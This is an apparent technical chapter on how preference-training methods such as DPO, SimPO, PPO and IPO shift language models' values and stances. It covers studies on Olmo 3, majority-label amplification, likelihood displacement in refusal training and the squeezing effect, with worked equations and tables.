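A developer could use a general preference dataset instead of choosing pairs for a single value. Bhatia and colleagues measured how much the two answers in each pair differ in stance in two popular general datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They classified stances as they had for the SFT data, giving each answer a probability of support, neutrality and opposition. The value gap is the straight-line distance between the two answers' sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the stances are identical and about 1.41 when one answer fully supports and the other fully opposes. If one answer has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the other has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the gap is 0.14.

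In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the answers differ mainly in verbosity, tone and writing style, which agrees with earlier audits. But they measured only the stances, so their claim about style rests on their reading of the data. The small gap would explain why preference training on these datasets barely changed their models' stances.

Andy Liu et al. seem to have found the opposite. Of the 334,610 pairs they judged, 82% had a clear winner on at least one of their 66 values, and the figure was 93% for pairs from UltraFeedback. Part of the reason is that they tested each pair on so many values. The two studies also define values differently. If two answers take the same neutral position on immigration but only one is preachy, they differ on one of Liu et al.'s values, "no preachy tone", while the other study would count the difference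 as style. A model can therefore learn little about political stances from general preference data but a good deal about manner, and a developer who wants to train honesty has to search for the pairs that show it.

### What Olmo 3 learned from its preference data

General preference data can also change values that nobody meant to train. In 2026, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after pretraining, SFT on reasoning, SFT on instructions, DPO, and reinforcement learning. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI had published every stage of the model and its data.

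Each of the test's 43,960 questions sets two of 265 values against each other without naming them. For each question, a Claude model wrote reference answers that ranged from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A judge model placed Olmo's answer on these scales, and the value with the higher placement won. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results to get a score for each value. The scores are relative, so one value can rise only if others fall.

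Olmo's values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO. They changed less during reasoning SFT and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. The base model complied with almost anything, so protective values such as responsiveness to trauma and age-appropriateness ranked low. Instruction SFT, which included safety examples, raised them. DPO then lowered them again and raised values such as luxury, sexual freedom and goal orientation. Researchers at Goodfire also found that this DPO dataset made models comply more often with harmful requests, even though its developers had curated it.

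Refusals account for some of this pattern. On many questions, the reference answer that most favours a protective value is a refusal, so a model that refuses less scores lower on that value. The MATS researchers therefore wrote a second version of the test without refusals. Scores on the safety-related values still tended to rise or fall together, though less strongly, which suggests that DPO had changed something broader than the refusal rate.

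Curci and colleagues note that Olmo 3's developers made some of their preference pairs by taking the preferred response from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model. Nobody has shown that this caused the loss of safety, but a model trained on such pairs can learn accidental differences between the two models.

### Predicting the change from the pairs

If the pairs determine what a model learns, it should be possible to predict the change before training. The MATS researchers tried this in four steps:

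1. They ran both answers in a pair through the model and subtracted the internal activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one.
2. They built a similar direction for each value from the test's reference answers.
3. They measured how far the average pair in the dataset pointed along each value's direction.
4. They ranked the values by this number and compared the ranking with the changes they saw after training.

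The researchers also tried gradients and text embeddings in place of activations. Most of the predictions were better than chance. Activations worked best for DPO, and a random 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as all of it. Text embeddings did well for SFT but failed on a dataset of buggy code. Training on that dataset lowered some safety-related values, although nothing in its text was about safety. The researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. Many values rise and fall with refusal, so a method that detects only whether a dataset encourages refusal would get much of the ranking right.

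Training on half of the data gave clearer results. DPO on HH-Helpful, a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, made Olmo's SFT model less safe, and DPO on only the less safe half of the pairs made it less safe still. Similarly, SFT on the safer half of WildChat made the model safer than SFT on all of it. The other half of each dataset had been pushing the model in the opposite direction. Training on that half alone produced smaller, less predictable changes, so a dataset's effect doesn't depend only on its average direction.

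The starting model also matters. The researchers ran DPO on about 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped. The difference between the answers was the same size in both runs, but the swapped labels, which favoured safety, changed the model more. The SFT model already leaned towards safety, and strengthening that leaning was easier than reversing it.

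The most surprising failure came from HH-Harmless, a set of comparisons meant to teach harmlessness. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but DPO made Olmo less safe. The researchers attribute this to even the chosen answers being much less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. DPO made the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, but the model also moved towards the general level of safety of both.

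Honesty pairs from old datasets could fail in the same way. Suppose one answer to the candle-shop owner calls the plan perfect and the other says the forecast "might be slightly optimistic". The second is more honest, and any of the three recipes could label it as chosen. But if the model would already point out the missing rent, training on that pair could make it less candid. A developer can check for this before training by having the current model answer a sample of the prompts and comparing its answers with the chosen ones.

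## How far can DPO move a value, and how firmly does it hold?

DPO can move a model's stance a long way when the answers in each pair clearly disagree, though the final stance also depends on the initial one. Ordinary preference data moves stances much less. An existing preference is hard to remove with DPO unless the new labels clearly favour the other side.

### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues took their SFT models and trained them further on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared DPO, PPO and SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a method that needs no reference model. SimPO minimises

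$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The loss compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and γ is the margin by which the chosen one should lead.

The table shows how training on UltraFeedback changed the average probability of a supportive or neutral stance on three topics.

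| Topic | Support, PPO | Support, DPO | Support, SimPO | Neutral, PPO | Neutral, DPO | Neutral, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That is fair for DPO, but a rise of 0.27 in support for climate action is not negligible. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases. Refusals count as neutral, so the models may simply have refused less often.

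Fewer refusals would also help explain why general preference data changed Olmo 3's values noticeably. On the test used for Olmo, a model that refuses less scores lower on many protective values, even if the stance it expresses on immigration stays the same. A small change in behaviour can reorder values that started close together. The two studies used different models and data, but their results don't contradict each other.

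### Pairs that take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues repeated the training on both versions of their dataset of opposing answers to find out whether the data or the algorithms had limited the shifts. The table shows how much the chosen stance rose in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Immigration, supportive answers chosen | Immigration, opposing answers chosen | Average of 11 topics, supportive | Average of 11 topics, opposing |
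|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

PPO hardly moved the model. Even with the opposing answers chosen, support for immigration fell by only 0.02. DPO moved it far in both directions, although the paper's text gives the 0.46 as a rise in support while its full results list it as a rise in opposition. SimPO's 0.15 rise in support is no larger than the 0.18 in the UltraFeedback results, so it may have little to do with the stances in the new pairs.

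The experiment shows that DPO can change stances when the pairs contrast clearly, but it is a poor test of which algorithm changes them most. Bhatia and colleagues took the settings for each method from earlier work, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They attribute SimPO's small shifts to its margin, because further training reduces the loss only slightly once the chosen answer leads by γ. Changing γ made little difference, which they take as a sign that SimPO inherently makes small changes. However, a low learning rate would also produce small shifts whatever the value of γ.

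They attribute PPO's smaller shift to the KL penalty, and found that weakening it let the model move further. But the DPO loss is derived from an objective with the same penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain why DPO moved the model so much more.

PPO also moved stances much further in the models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. When the chosen answers expressed opposition, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 across the 11 topics, compared with 0.27 for DPO. These figures may be wrong, because the paper prints identical shifts for the Llama and Qwen models, and at least one set must be a mistake.

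### The size of a shift and where it ends

On immigration, DPO shifted the model almost as far toward opposition as toward support, yet Bhatia and colleagues describe the shift toward support as amplifying the model's stance and the shift toward opposition as only a partial change. These descriptions refer to where the model ended up. Suppose it began at 30% support, 67% neutral and 3% opposition. A rise of 53 percentage points would take support to 83%, while a rise of 46 points would take opposition to 49%. The first model would have a clear stance and the second would be divided, mainly because support started higher.

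Immigration isn't typical of the 11 topics either. In the same Llama model, choosing the opposing answers produced the larger shift on six of them. On abortion, it raised opposition by 0.90, so a model that had been mostly neutral became at least 90% opposed. The Qwen model trained on WildChat fits the researchers' account better. On average, choosing the supporting answers raised its support by 0.44, while choosing the opposing answers raised its opposition by 0.23.

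Their explanation is that DPO's gradient is strongest when the reference model already gives the chosen answer a fairly high probability. The formula for the gradient doesn't bear this out. The weight on each pair depends on how much the two probabilities have changed since training began, so at the first step it is 0.5 for every pair. The rest of the gradient is the difference between two directions. If each answer had its own adjustable score $s$, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities, that difference would be

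$$\nabla_{s}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_{s}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)=e_c-e_r$$

where $e_c$ has a 1 in the chosen answer's place and zeros elsewhere, and $e_r$ does the same for the rejected answer. No probability appears on the right-hand side, so a rare answer gets the same push as a common one.

Equal pushes from different starting stances still lead to different end points, as the earlier log-odds example showed. The closed-form solution fits this, since it multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that doesn't depend on those odds. Bhatia and colleagues are therefore right that the starting stance matters, but it would matter even if the gradient didn't favour familiar answers. Real answers share parameters, which may make some stances easier to learn than others, but the loss doesn't imply that the familiar ones will be easier.

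### What changing β did

Bhatia and colleagues also write that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to the reference. This contradicts the derivation of DPO, in which a smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference. For PPO, they describe β in the standard way, with a smaller value allowing more movement. They report confirming their claim about DPO by varying β and tracking the Llama model's support on three topics.

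Kruzhilov's training runs behaved like this only at a very low β and with a plain optimiser. Bhatia and colleagues used Adam, which hides much of the effect.

A larger sweep mostly agrees with the derivation. Arora and colleagues trained eight models on each of 15 values at four settings of β, with the learning rate fixed. The table gives the average percentage, across models, of responses that expressed the target value when the system prompt also included an instruction to express it.

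| Target value | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 82 | 47 | 43 | 39 |
| Honesty | 59 | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| Creativity | 51 | 22 | 13 | 10 |
| Justice | 59 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Empathy | 69 | 71 | 63 | 57 |
| Deception | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average of all 15 | 40 | 21 | 19 | 18 |

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 increased expression for 12 of the 15 values, all except empathy, deception and violence. Raising β above 0.1 had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the system prompt was already producing most of the expression that remained.

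The differences between columns are more reliable than the percentages themselves. At β = 0.1 the average in this table is 21%, but the same paper's main results imply about 34% for what should be the same setting.

### When the labels disagree

In the experiments described so far, every label favoured the same side. Real preference data often contains conflicting opinions, and *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Yang Liu et al., 2026) examines what a model learns from them. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and compared Democrats with Republicans, more educated people with less educated people, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for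 religion.

They used half of the questions for training, each in 25 different wordings, and kept the other half for testing. For each comparison they built 11 datasets, in which the share of labels favouring the first group, $p$, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. For DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and $p$ was the share of pairs in which the first group's answer was marked as chosen.

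Yang Liu et al. trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. Each began with SFT. One stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, with GRPO, or with both in either order. Only the last stage used the mixture being tested, while earlier stages used balanced data. They then measured agreement with the first group:

$$\text{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model's most probable answer matched each group's most common answer. If 60% of the labels are Democratic and the model matches the Democrats' most common answer on 80% of these questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. The table averages this amplification over the three models and three comparisons, excluding the balanced and completely one-sided datasets. A negative number means the model was more balanced than its data.

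| Training path | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

The highest possible average is 25 points, so DPO after SFT reached about two-thirds of the maximum. The two paths that ended in GRPO amplified least. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority in their data, but less strongly than the data did.

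Some of the amplification comes from counting only the most probable answer. A model that gave the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question would have copied the mixture exactly but still get an agreement score of 100%. When Yang Liu et al. used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most for SFT, but didn't disappear.

DPO's objective also amplifies the majority preference in the labels. Suppose 60% of labels favour one of two answers, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. With perfect training, the model would favour the majority answer by odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. So if a developer's raters prefer the candid review of a business plan 60% of the time, the trained model may be candid far more often than that.

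When all eight of GRPO's samples for a question give the same answer, their rewards are almost equal and the model barely changes. After DPO, the model puts a very high probability on one answer, which may be why GRPO then did so little. The weak amplification when GRPO follows DPO could therefore be due to either weak learning or faithful copying.

Amplification persisted in several checks, including training all parameters, starting from instruct models and adding five times as many general-knowledge examples to the SFT data. It largely went away when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, and agreement then roughly followed the mixture.

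The training examples always listed the answer options in the same order, and the model answered with a number. When the researchers reversed the order, the effect mostly reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers now agreed more with Republicans. They had apparently learned which number to choose for each question more than which opinion to hold. Ordinary instruct models were also sensitive to order, but the study is still better evidence about how DPO handles conflicting labels than about political values.

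### Undoing a preference

Yang Liu et al. also tested whether more training could remove a preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of a Llama model, whose answers ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic, and trained each one further on every mixture. A second round of SFT could neutralise any of them with data in which between 40% and 60% of the answers were Democratic.

DPO on balanced data left each model close to where it had started. The model that began wholly Republican stayed Republican when 60% of the new labels were Democratic, became neutral at 70% and turned Democratic at 80%. GRPO couldn't move this model out of the Republican range even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the model almost never sampled one.

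The closed-form solution predicts DPO's result. When half of the labels favour each answer, the factor that multiplies the reference model's odds is $(0.5/0.5)^{1/\beta}=1$, so the best model has exactly the odds it started with. Reaching even odds requires a share of opposing labels α that satisfies

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}=R^{\,\beta}$$

where $R$ is the reference model's odds in favour of its existing answer. At β = 0.1, the required share is 61% if those odds are 99 to 1 and 72% if they are 10,000 to 1. SFT has no reference model, and its best solution is to match the data whatever the model did before. SFT's learning rate was also 40 times higher in these experiments, so it had a practical advantage as well.

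Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least reliable at removing a preference. When DPO came first, 4 to 8 of the 11 starting models could not reach neutrality on any mixture, depending on the model family. When GRPO came first, the number ranged from 0 to 7.

A developer can make a flattering chatbot neutral by adding pairs that consistently favour candour, because almost all the labels then push the model in the same direction. Adding equal numbers of pairs that favour candour and flattery won't make it neutral.

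### Whether the change lasts

Two models that give the same answers can differ in how easily someone can change those answers. Yang Liu et al. tried five ways of pushing a model towards the other group's answers and measured how many of its original answers switched. Two methods altered the prompt and one altered the model's internal activations. The other two changed its parameters, one by halving the update from the last training stage and the other by fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples.

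Models that had a clear preference after their first SFT stage resisted the prompts better than those that began neutral. An instruction to ignore the question and give the opposing answer switched 38% of answers in OLMo models that began neutral, but only 6% or 7% in those that began with a clear preference.

A preference was easier to undo by changing the model's parameters if it had replaced an earlier preference during training. Halving the last update switched 38% of answers in OLMo models whose first preference had been replaced, compared with 2% in those that had kept it. Fine-tuning on the 40 examples switched 64% and 26% respectively. The other two model families showed the same pattern for the prompts and the parameter changes, but the results for internal activations varied.

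If this carries over to honesty, a model that learned to flatter during SFT and to be candid during DPO may give good answers but easily lose its candour in later training. A developer could test this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few dozen unrelated or mildly flattering examples and measuring its honesty again.

### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often use one model's answers to train a smaller one. To test whether this also transfers preferences, Yang Liu et al. took pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences and had each model answer 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering commonsense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three smaller models on this data, which contained no opinion questions.

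The smaller models leaned slightly towards the preferences of their teacher models. On survey questions from the original training set, the two teachers differed by 63 points of agreement on average, while the smaller models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. On new survey questions, the smaller models differed by 1.0 to 3.8 points.

One way the preference may have passed is through a habit of choosing certain option numbers. On the commonsense questions, option 1 was correct 51% of the time, but teachers chose it from 13% to 95% of the time. However, the preference also passed through the general-knowledge questions, which used letters instead of numbers, and the mathematics questions, which had written solutions.

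These differences are small enough to need more repetitions. In a separate check on the larger models, changing only the random seed typically moved agreement by 1 to 8 points. However, the average difference was positive for every training path, benchmark and smaller model, which would be unlikely from noise alone. DPO teachers passed on the least, and those trained with SFT and then GRPO passed on the most.

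## What goes wrong inside DPO when it is pushed hard?

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair. A developer who keeps widening that gap can make the model less likely to give the chosen answers, or make its writing repetitive, even as the loss keeps falling. Pushing hard can mean lowering β below the usual 0.1, making many passes over the data or using a high learning rate. It can also mean using extreme pairs, such as pairs that always favour the same value or pairs whose rejected answers the model would hardly ever give. Some of the failures below appeared after only one pass over a few hundred pairs.

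### Both answers can become less likely

In the earlier worked pair, with β = 0.1, log-ratios of +2 for the candid answer and −3 for the flattering one gave a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −4 and −9 give the same loss.

| Log-ratios | Candid answer, compared with before | Flattering answer, compared with before | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −3 | 7.4 times as likely | 1/20 as likely | 0.474 |
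| −4 and −9 | 1/55 as likely | 1/8,100 as likely | 0.474 |

The second row is an example of likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines this as when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls while the loss also falls.

Probabilities add up to one, so if the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Suppose a model starts out giving the candle-shop owner a candid review 20% of the time, a flattering one 60% and a vague one 20%. After training, it gives a candid review 10% of the time, a flattering one 5% and a vague one 85%. The odds of a candid review against a flattering one have risen from 1:3 to 2:1, so the loss has fallen, but the owner gets a candid review half as often.

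Displacement can also be harmless. A candid 200-word review can be worded in a vast number of ways, and if probability moves from one wording to other candid reviews, the user loses nothing. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers.

Part of the fall is simple arithmetic. If the answers in the pairs are samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

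$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho_\theta(x,y)\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

so any change to the model makes its old answers less likely on average. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument of this kind, which concludes that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. That goes too far, because the equation covers chosen and rejected answers together. If a model moves from giving two answers equally often to giving the chosen one 90% of the time, the log-ratios are +0.59 and −1.61. Their average is negative, but the chosen answer has gained.

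### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the smallest case they could build. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the model replied with one word. After a short SFT stage, they ran DPO on a single prompt at β = 0.1, with one word chosen and another rejected. They repeated this ten times for each pair of words.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3% at its lowest. This was benign, because the words that became more likely were other spellings of "yes". Training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 98% to 39%, and the words that became more likely included "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

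The paper's best-known example is training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", which can make "Yes" much more likely. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points after five training steps. By step 25, the largest gain was 90 points, for lower-case "no". The reversal of meaning was temporary in that model, so the harm would have depended on when training stopped.

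The explanation lies in how a model scores words. It holds a vector $w_z$ for each word $z$, a list of numbers that partly captures the word's meaning, and compares it with its internal representation $h$ of the prompt. The score is the product $\langle w_z,h\rangle$. A DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $w_c-w_r$, the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's, so the score of any word changes in proportion to

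$$\langle w_z,\;w_c-w_r\rangle$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (2, 0), "No" is (−2, 0) and "Never" is (−3, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −4. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as the loss requires, but only the score of "Yes" has risen. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, and the subtraction removes the disagreement they have in common. Real vectors have thousands of numbers and also change during training, but the same thing can happen.

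For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity that they call the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_c,H_r\rangle-\lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

$H_c$ is the sum of the model's internal representations just before each token of the chosen answer, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score should mean more displacement. To test this, three models were trained on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. Sets with higher scores caused more displacement every time, and training on low-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The amount of text that differed between the two answers did not predict displacement.

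### A model trained to refuse that refused less

The same paper has the clearest case of this failure in training for a single value. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests more reliably. They took about 435 unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench and had each model answer every prompt twice. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and they marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied. If both answers were of the same type, a general reward model chose the preferred one. They then trained each model with DPO for one pass over 85% of the prompts, at β = 0.1.

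On those training prompts, refusals fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for the Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama model. They fell by similar amounts on the prompts held back for testing. For example, the Llama model had originally declined twice, in almost the same words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO made one refusal less likely than the other, and probability moved from refusals in general to compliance. Refusals fell in the same way when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers.

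The researchers tried three repairs: adding an SFT term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and using human-labelled pairs of responses from a range of other models, with one refusal and one harmful answer in each pair.

| Training | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
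| DPO with an SFT term | +20 | +29 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −46 | −28 | Rose most clearly |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +55 | +25 | Did not fall |

Filtering worked better than the SFT term, but the chosen answers still lost a lot of probability, most of which must have gone to other refusals. A developer can therefore detect displacement by tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers, but has to read new answers from the model to find out whether it did any harm.

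Razin and colleagues pushed the models fairly hard, trying five learning rates and using the highest at which training stayed stable. The run on human-labelled pairs used a learning rate a fifth as high, so that row isn't a clean comparison. The filtered run used the same rate as the failed one, but on only about 18 pairs. Less training might explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually benign there.

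An honesty dataset could contain the same kind of pair. If the current model mentions the missing rent in both reviews, a judge may still prefer one of them. Training on that preference teaches the model little about candour and could lower the probability of both reviews.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen answer

The SFT term in the table rewards the chosen answer directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]$$

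With a single pair, an SFT term on the chosen answer with weight λ adds $\lambda\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\rVert^2$ to the speed at which that answer's log-probability rises. This amount is never negative, so a large enough λ prevents displacement. But as in any SFT, the model also learns the chosen answers' length and tone. The idea is about as old as DPO. The survey of DPO by Liu and colleagues describes a similar term in SLiC-HF, a 2023 method that also stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers once it reaches a set size.

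DPO-Positive applies a penalty only when it is needed. It subtracts an amount from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less likely than under the reference model:

$$\text{margin}=\beta\Big(\rho_\theta(x,y_c)-\rho_\theta(x,y_r)-\lambda\max\big(0,-\rho_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\Big)$$

With λ = 1, log-ratios of +2 and −3 still give a loss of 0.474, but −4 and −9, which previously gave the same loss, now give 0.644.

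Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO-Positive with ordinary DPO by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 32.6% after DPO-Positive. But when they measured how often three models ranked the better of two answers higher, DPO-Positive beat DPO in only 8 of 12 comparisons. None of these tests measures displacement directly.

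### When the same answer always wins

Single-value pairs are one-sided by design, so in an honesty dataset the more honest answer always wins. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why such labels weaken the restraint that β is supposed to provide.

Under the earlier formula for perfect training, the log-odds change by the reward gap, $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, divided by β, where α is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer.

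| Share preferring the chosen answer | Reward gap | Change in log-odds, β = 0.1 | Change in log-odds, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.4 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 92 | 9.2 |
| 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

A developer can limit the change in the first three rows by raising β. In the last row, the best model never gives the rejected answer, whatever the value of β.

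Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when opinion is divided. If 80% of raters would prefer the candid review, three raters chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time. With one label per pair, the data always look unanimous.

One-sided labels are probably worse across a whole dataset than in a single pair, because the pairs share parameters. Suppose one parameter $s$ sets how far training shifts the log-odds towards candour on every prompt. If every pair favours candour, a larger $s$ always lowers the loss. If a tenth of the pairs favoured flattery, the loss would be lowest at $s=\log(9)/\beta$, or about 22 at β = 0.1. Ordinary helpfulness data contains conflicting preferences that limit $s$ in this way, and selecting pairs for one value removes them.

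A separate reward model trained on the same labels also has an infinite score gap as its target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that in practice the gap it learns falls well short of this, partly because developers regularise the model by penalising extreme scores. Because the learned gap is finite, the KL penalty still works in the second stage. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

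Their experiments used only toy problems. In one, a model could give three answers, and the data compared each pair once. The first answer beat both others, and the second beat the third. The model trained with DPO ended up always giving the first answer, whatever the value of β. These runs trained on the three comparisons for 18,000 steps. A language model's training usually ends much sooner, while the gap between preferred and rejected answers is still finite, and stopping early also helps limit overfitting.

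Their repair is IPO (identity preference optimisation), which gives the gap a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\rho_\theta(x,y_c)-\rho_\theta(x,y_r)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the log-ratio gap between the preferred and rejected responses is 5. The loss rises if the gap grows beyond that, so labels that always favour the same response can't push it to infinity. In the toy problems, IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was high.

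However, IPO doesn't prevent displacement. If the target gap between the two log-ratios is 5, then +2 and −3 give a loss of zero, and so do −4 and −9. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers but not how far either has moved from the reference model. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, refusals fell again.

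IPO's fixed target is also the same for every pair, however strongly the reference model prefers the rejected answer. Chen and colleagues proved that a model can reach an IPO loss of zero and still rank the two answers in the wrong order. At β = 0.1, this happens if the reference model gives the rejected answer more than about 148 times the probability of the chosen one.

The evidence from real language models is mixed. In Gopalan and colleagues' MMLU-Pro test, IPO scored 31.7% and DPO scored 27.1%. For the two smaller models, IPO beat DPO at ranking answers in only four of eight comparisons.

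### The squeezing effect

Displacement can come from similar answers, but it can also arise when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, as Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

Suppose the model is partway through a rejected answer. It gives the next token in that answer a probability of 1%, and gives three other tokens 70%, 20% and 9%. A training step that lowers the first token's score also raises every other token's score, in proportion to that token's current probability. The favourite therefore gains most. After one large step, the probabilities are as follows:

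| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 70% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 14% |
| Third | 9% | 6% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token started with a probability below 1%, yet pushing it down raised the most likely token's probability by ten percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from tokens that training never targeted. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token is very unlikely and one other token is already much more likely than the rest.

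If the answers were single words, the upward push on the chosen one would cancel this effect, which is why the simplified gradient in the previous section contained no probabilities. Longer answers diverge after a few words, and from then on the downward push on a token in the rejected answer has no matching upward push at the same point in the text.

To check this in real models, Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both and several other texts. All of these became less likely during DPO. But the model's most likely token at each point in the chosen answer became more likely, and the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data.

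So the lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely, which need not be good answers. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why heavily trained models sometimes repeat the same phrases. In single-value training, a model could become more confident in its old habits while the gap between candid and flattering answers kept widening. They also found that the probability of the chosen answers fell further when the model had spent longer in SFT before DPO, presumably because SFT had already made some outputs much more likely than others.

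They remedy this by including both the chosen and the rejected answers in the SFT stage. The rejected answers are then no longer unlikely when DPO begins, so lowering their probability does less unintended damage. The table shows this method's win rate against the usual recipe, as judged by two models.

| Passes of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
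| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The remedy makes sense when both answers are reasonable. It is less attractive for a single value, because the developer would first have to train the model on the behaviour they want to prevent, such as flattery or, for safety, harmful answers.

Drawing the rejected answers from the current model, as online DPO does, also avoids pushing down unlikely text. Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason online DPO often works better. But it doesn't solve the problem of similar answers, since the failed refusal experiment also used the models' own answers.

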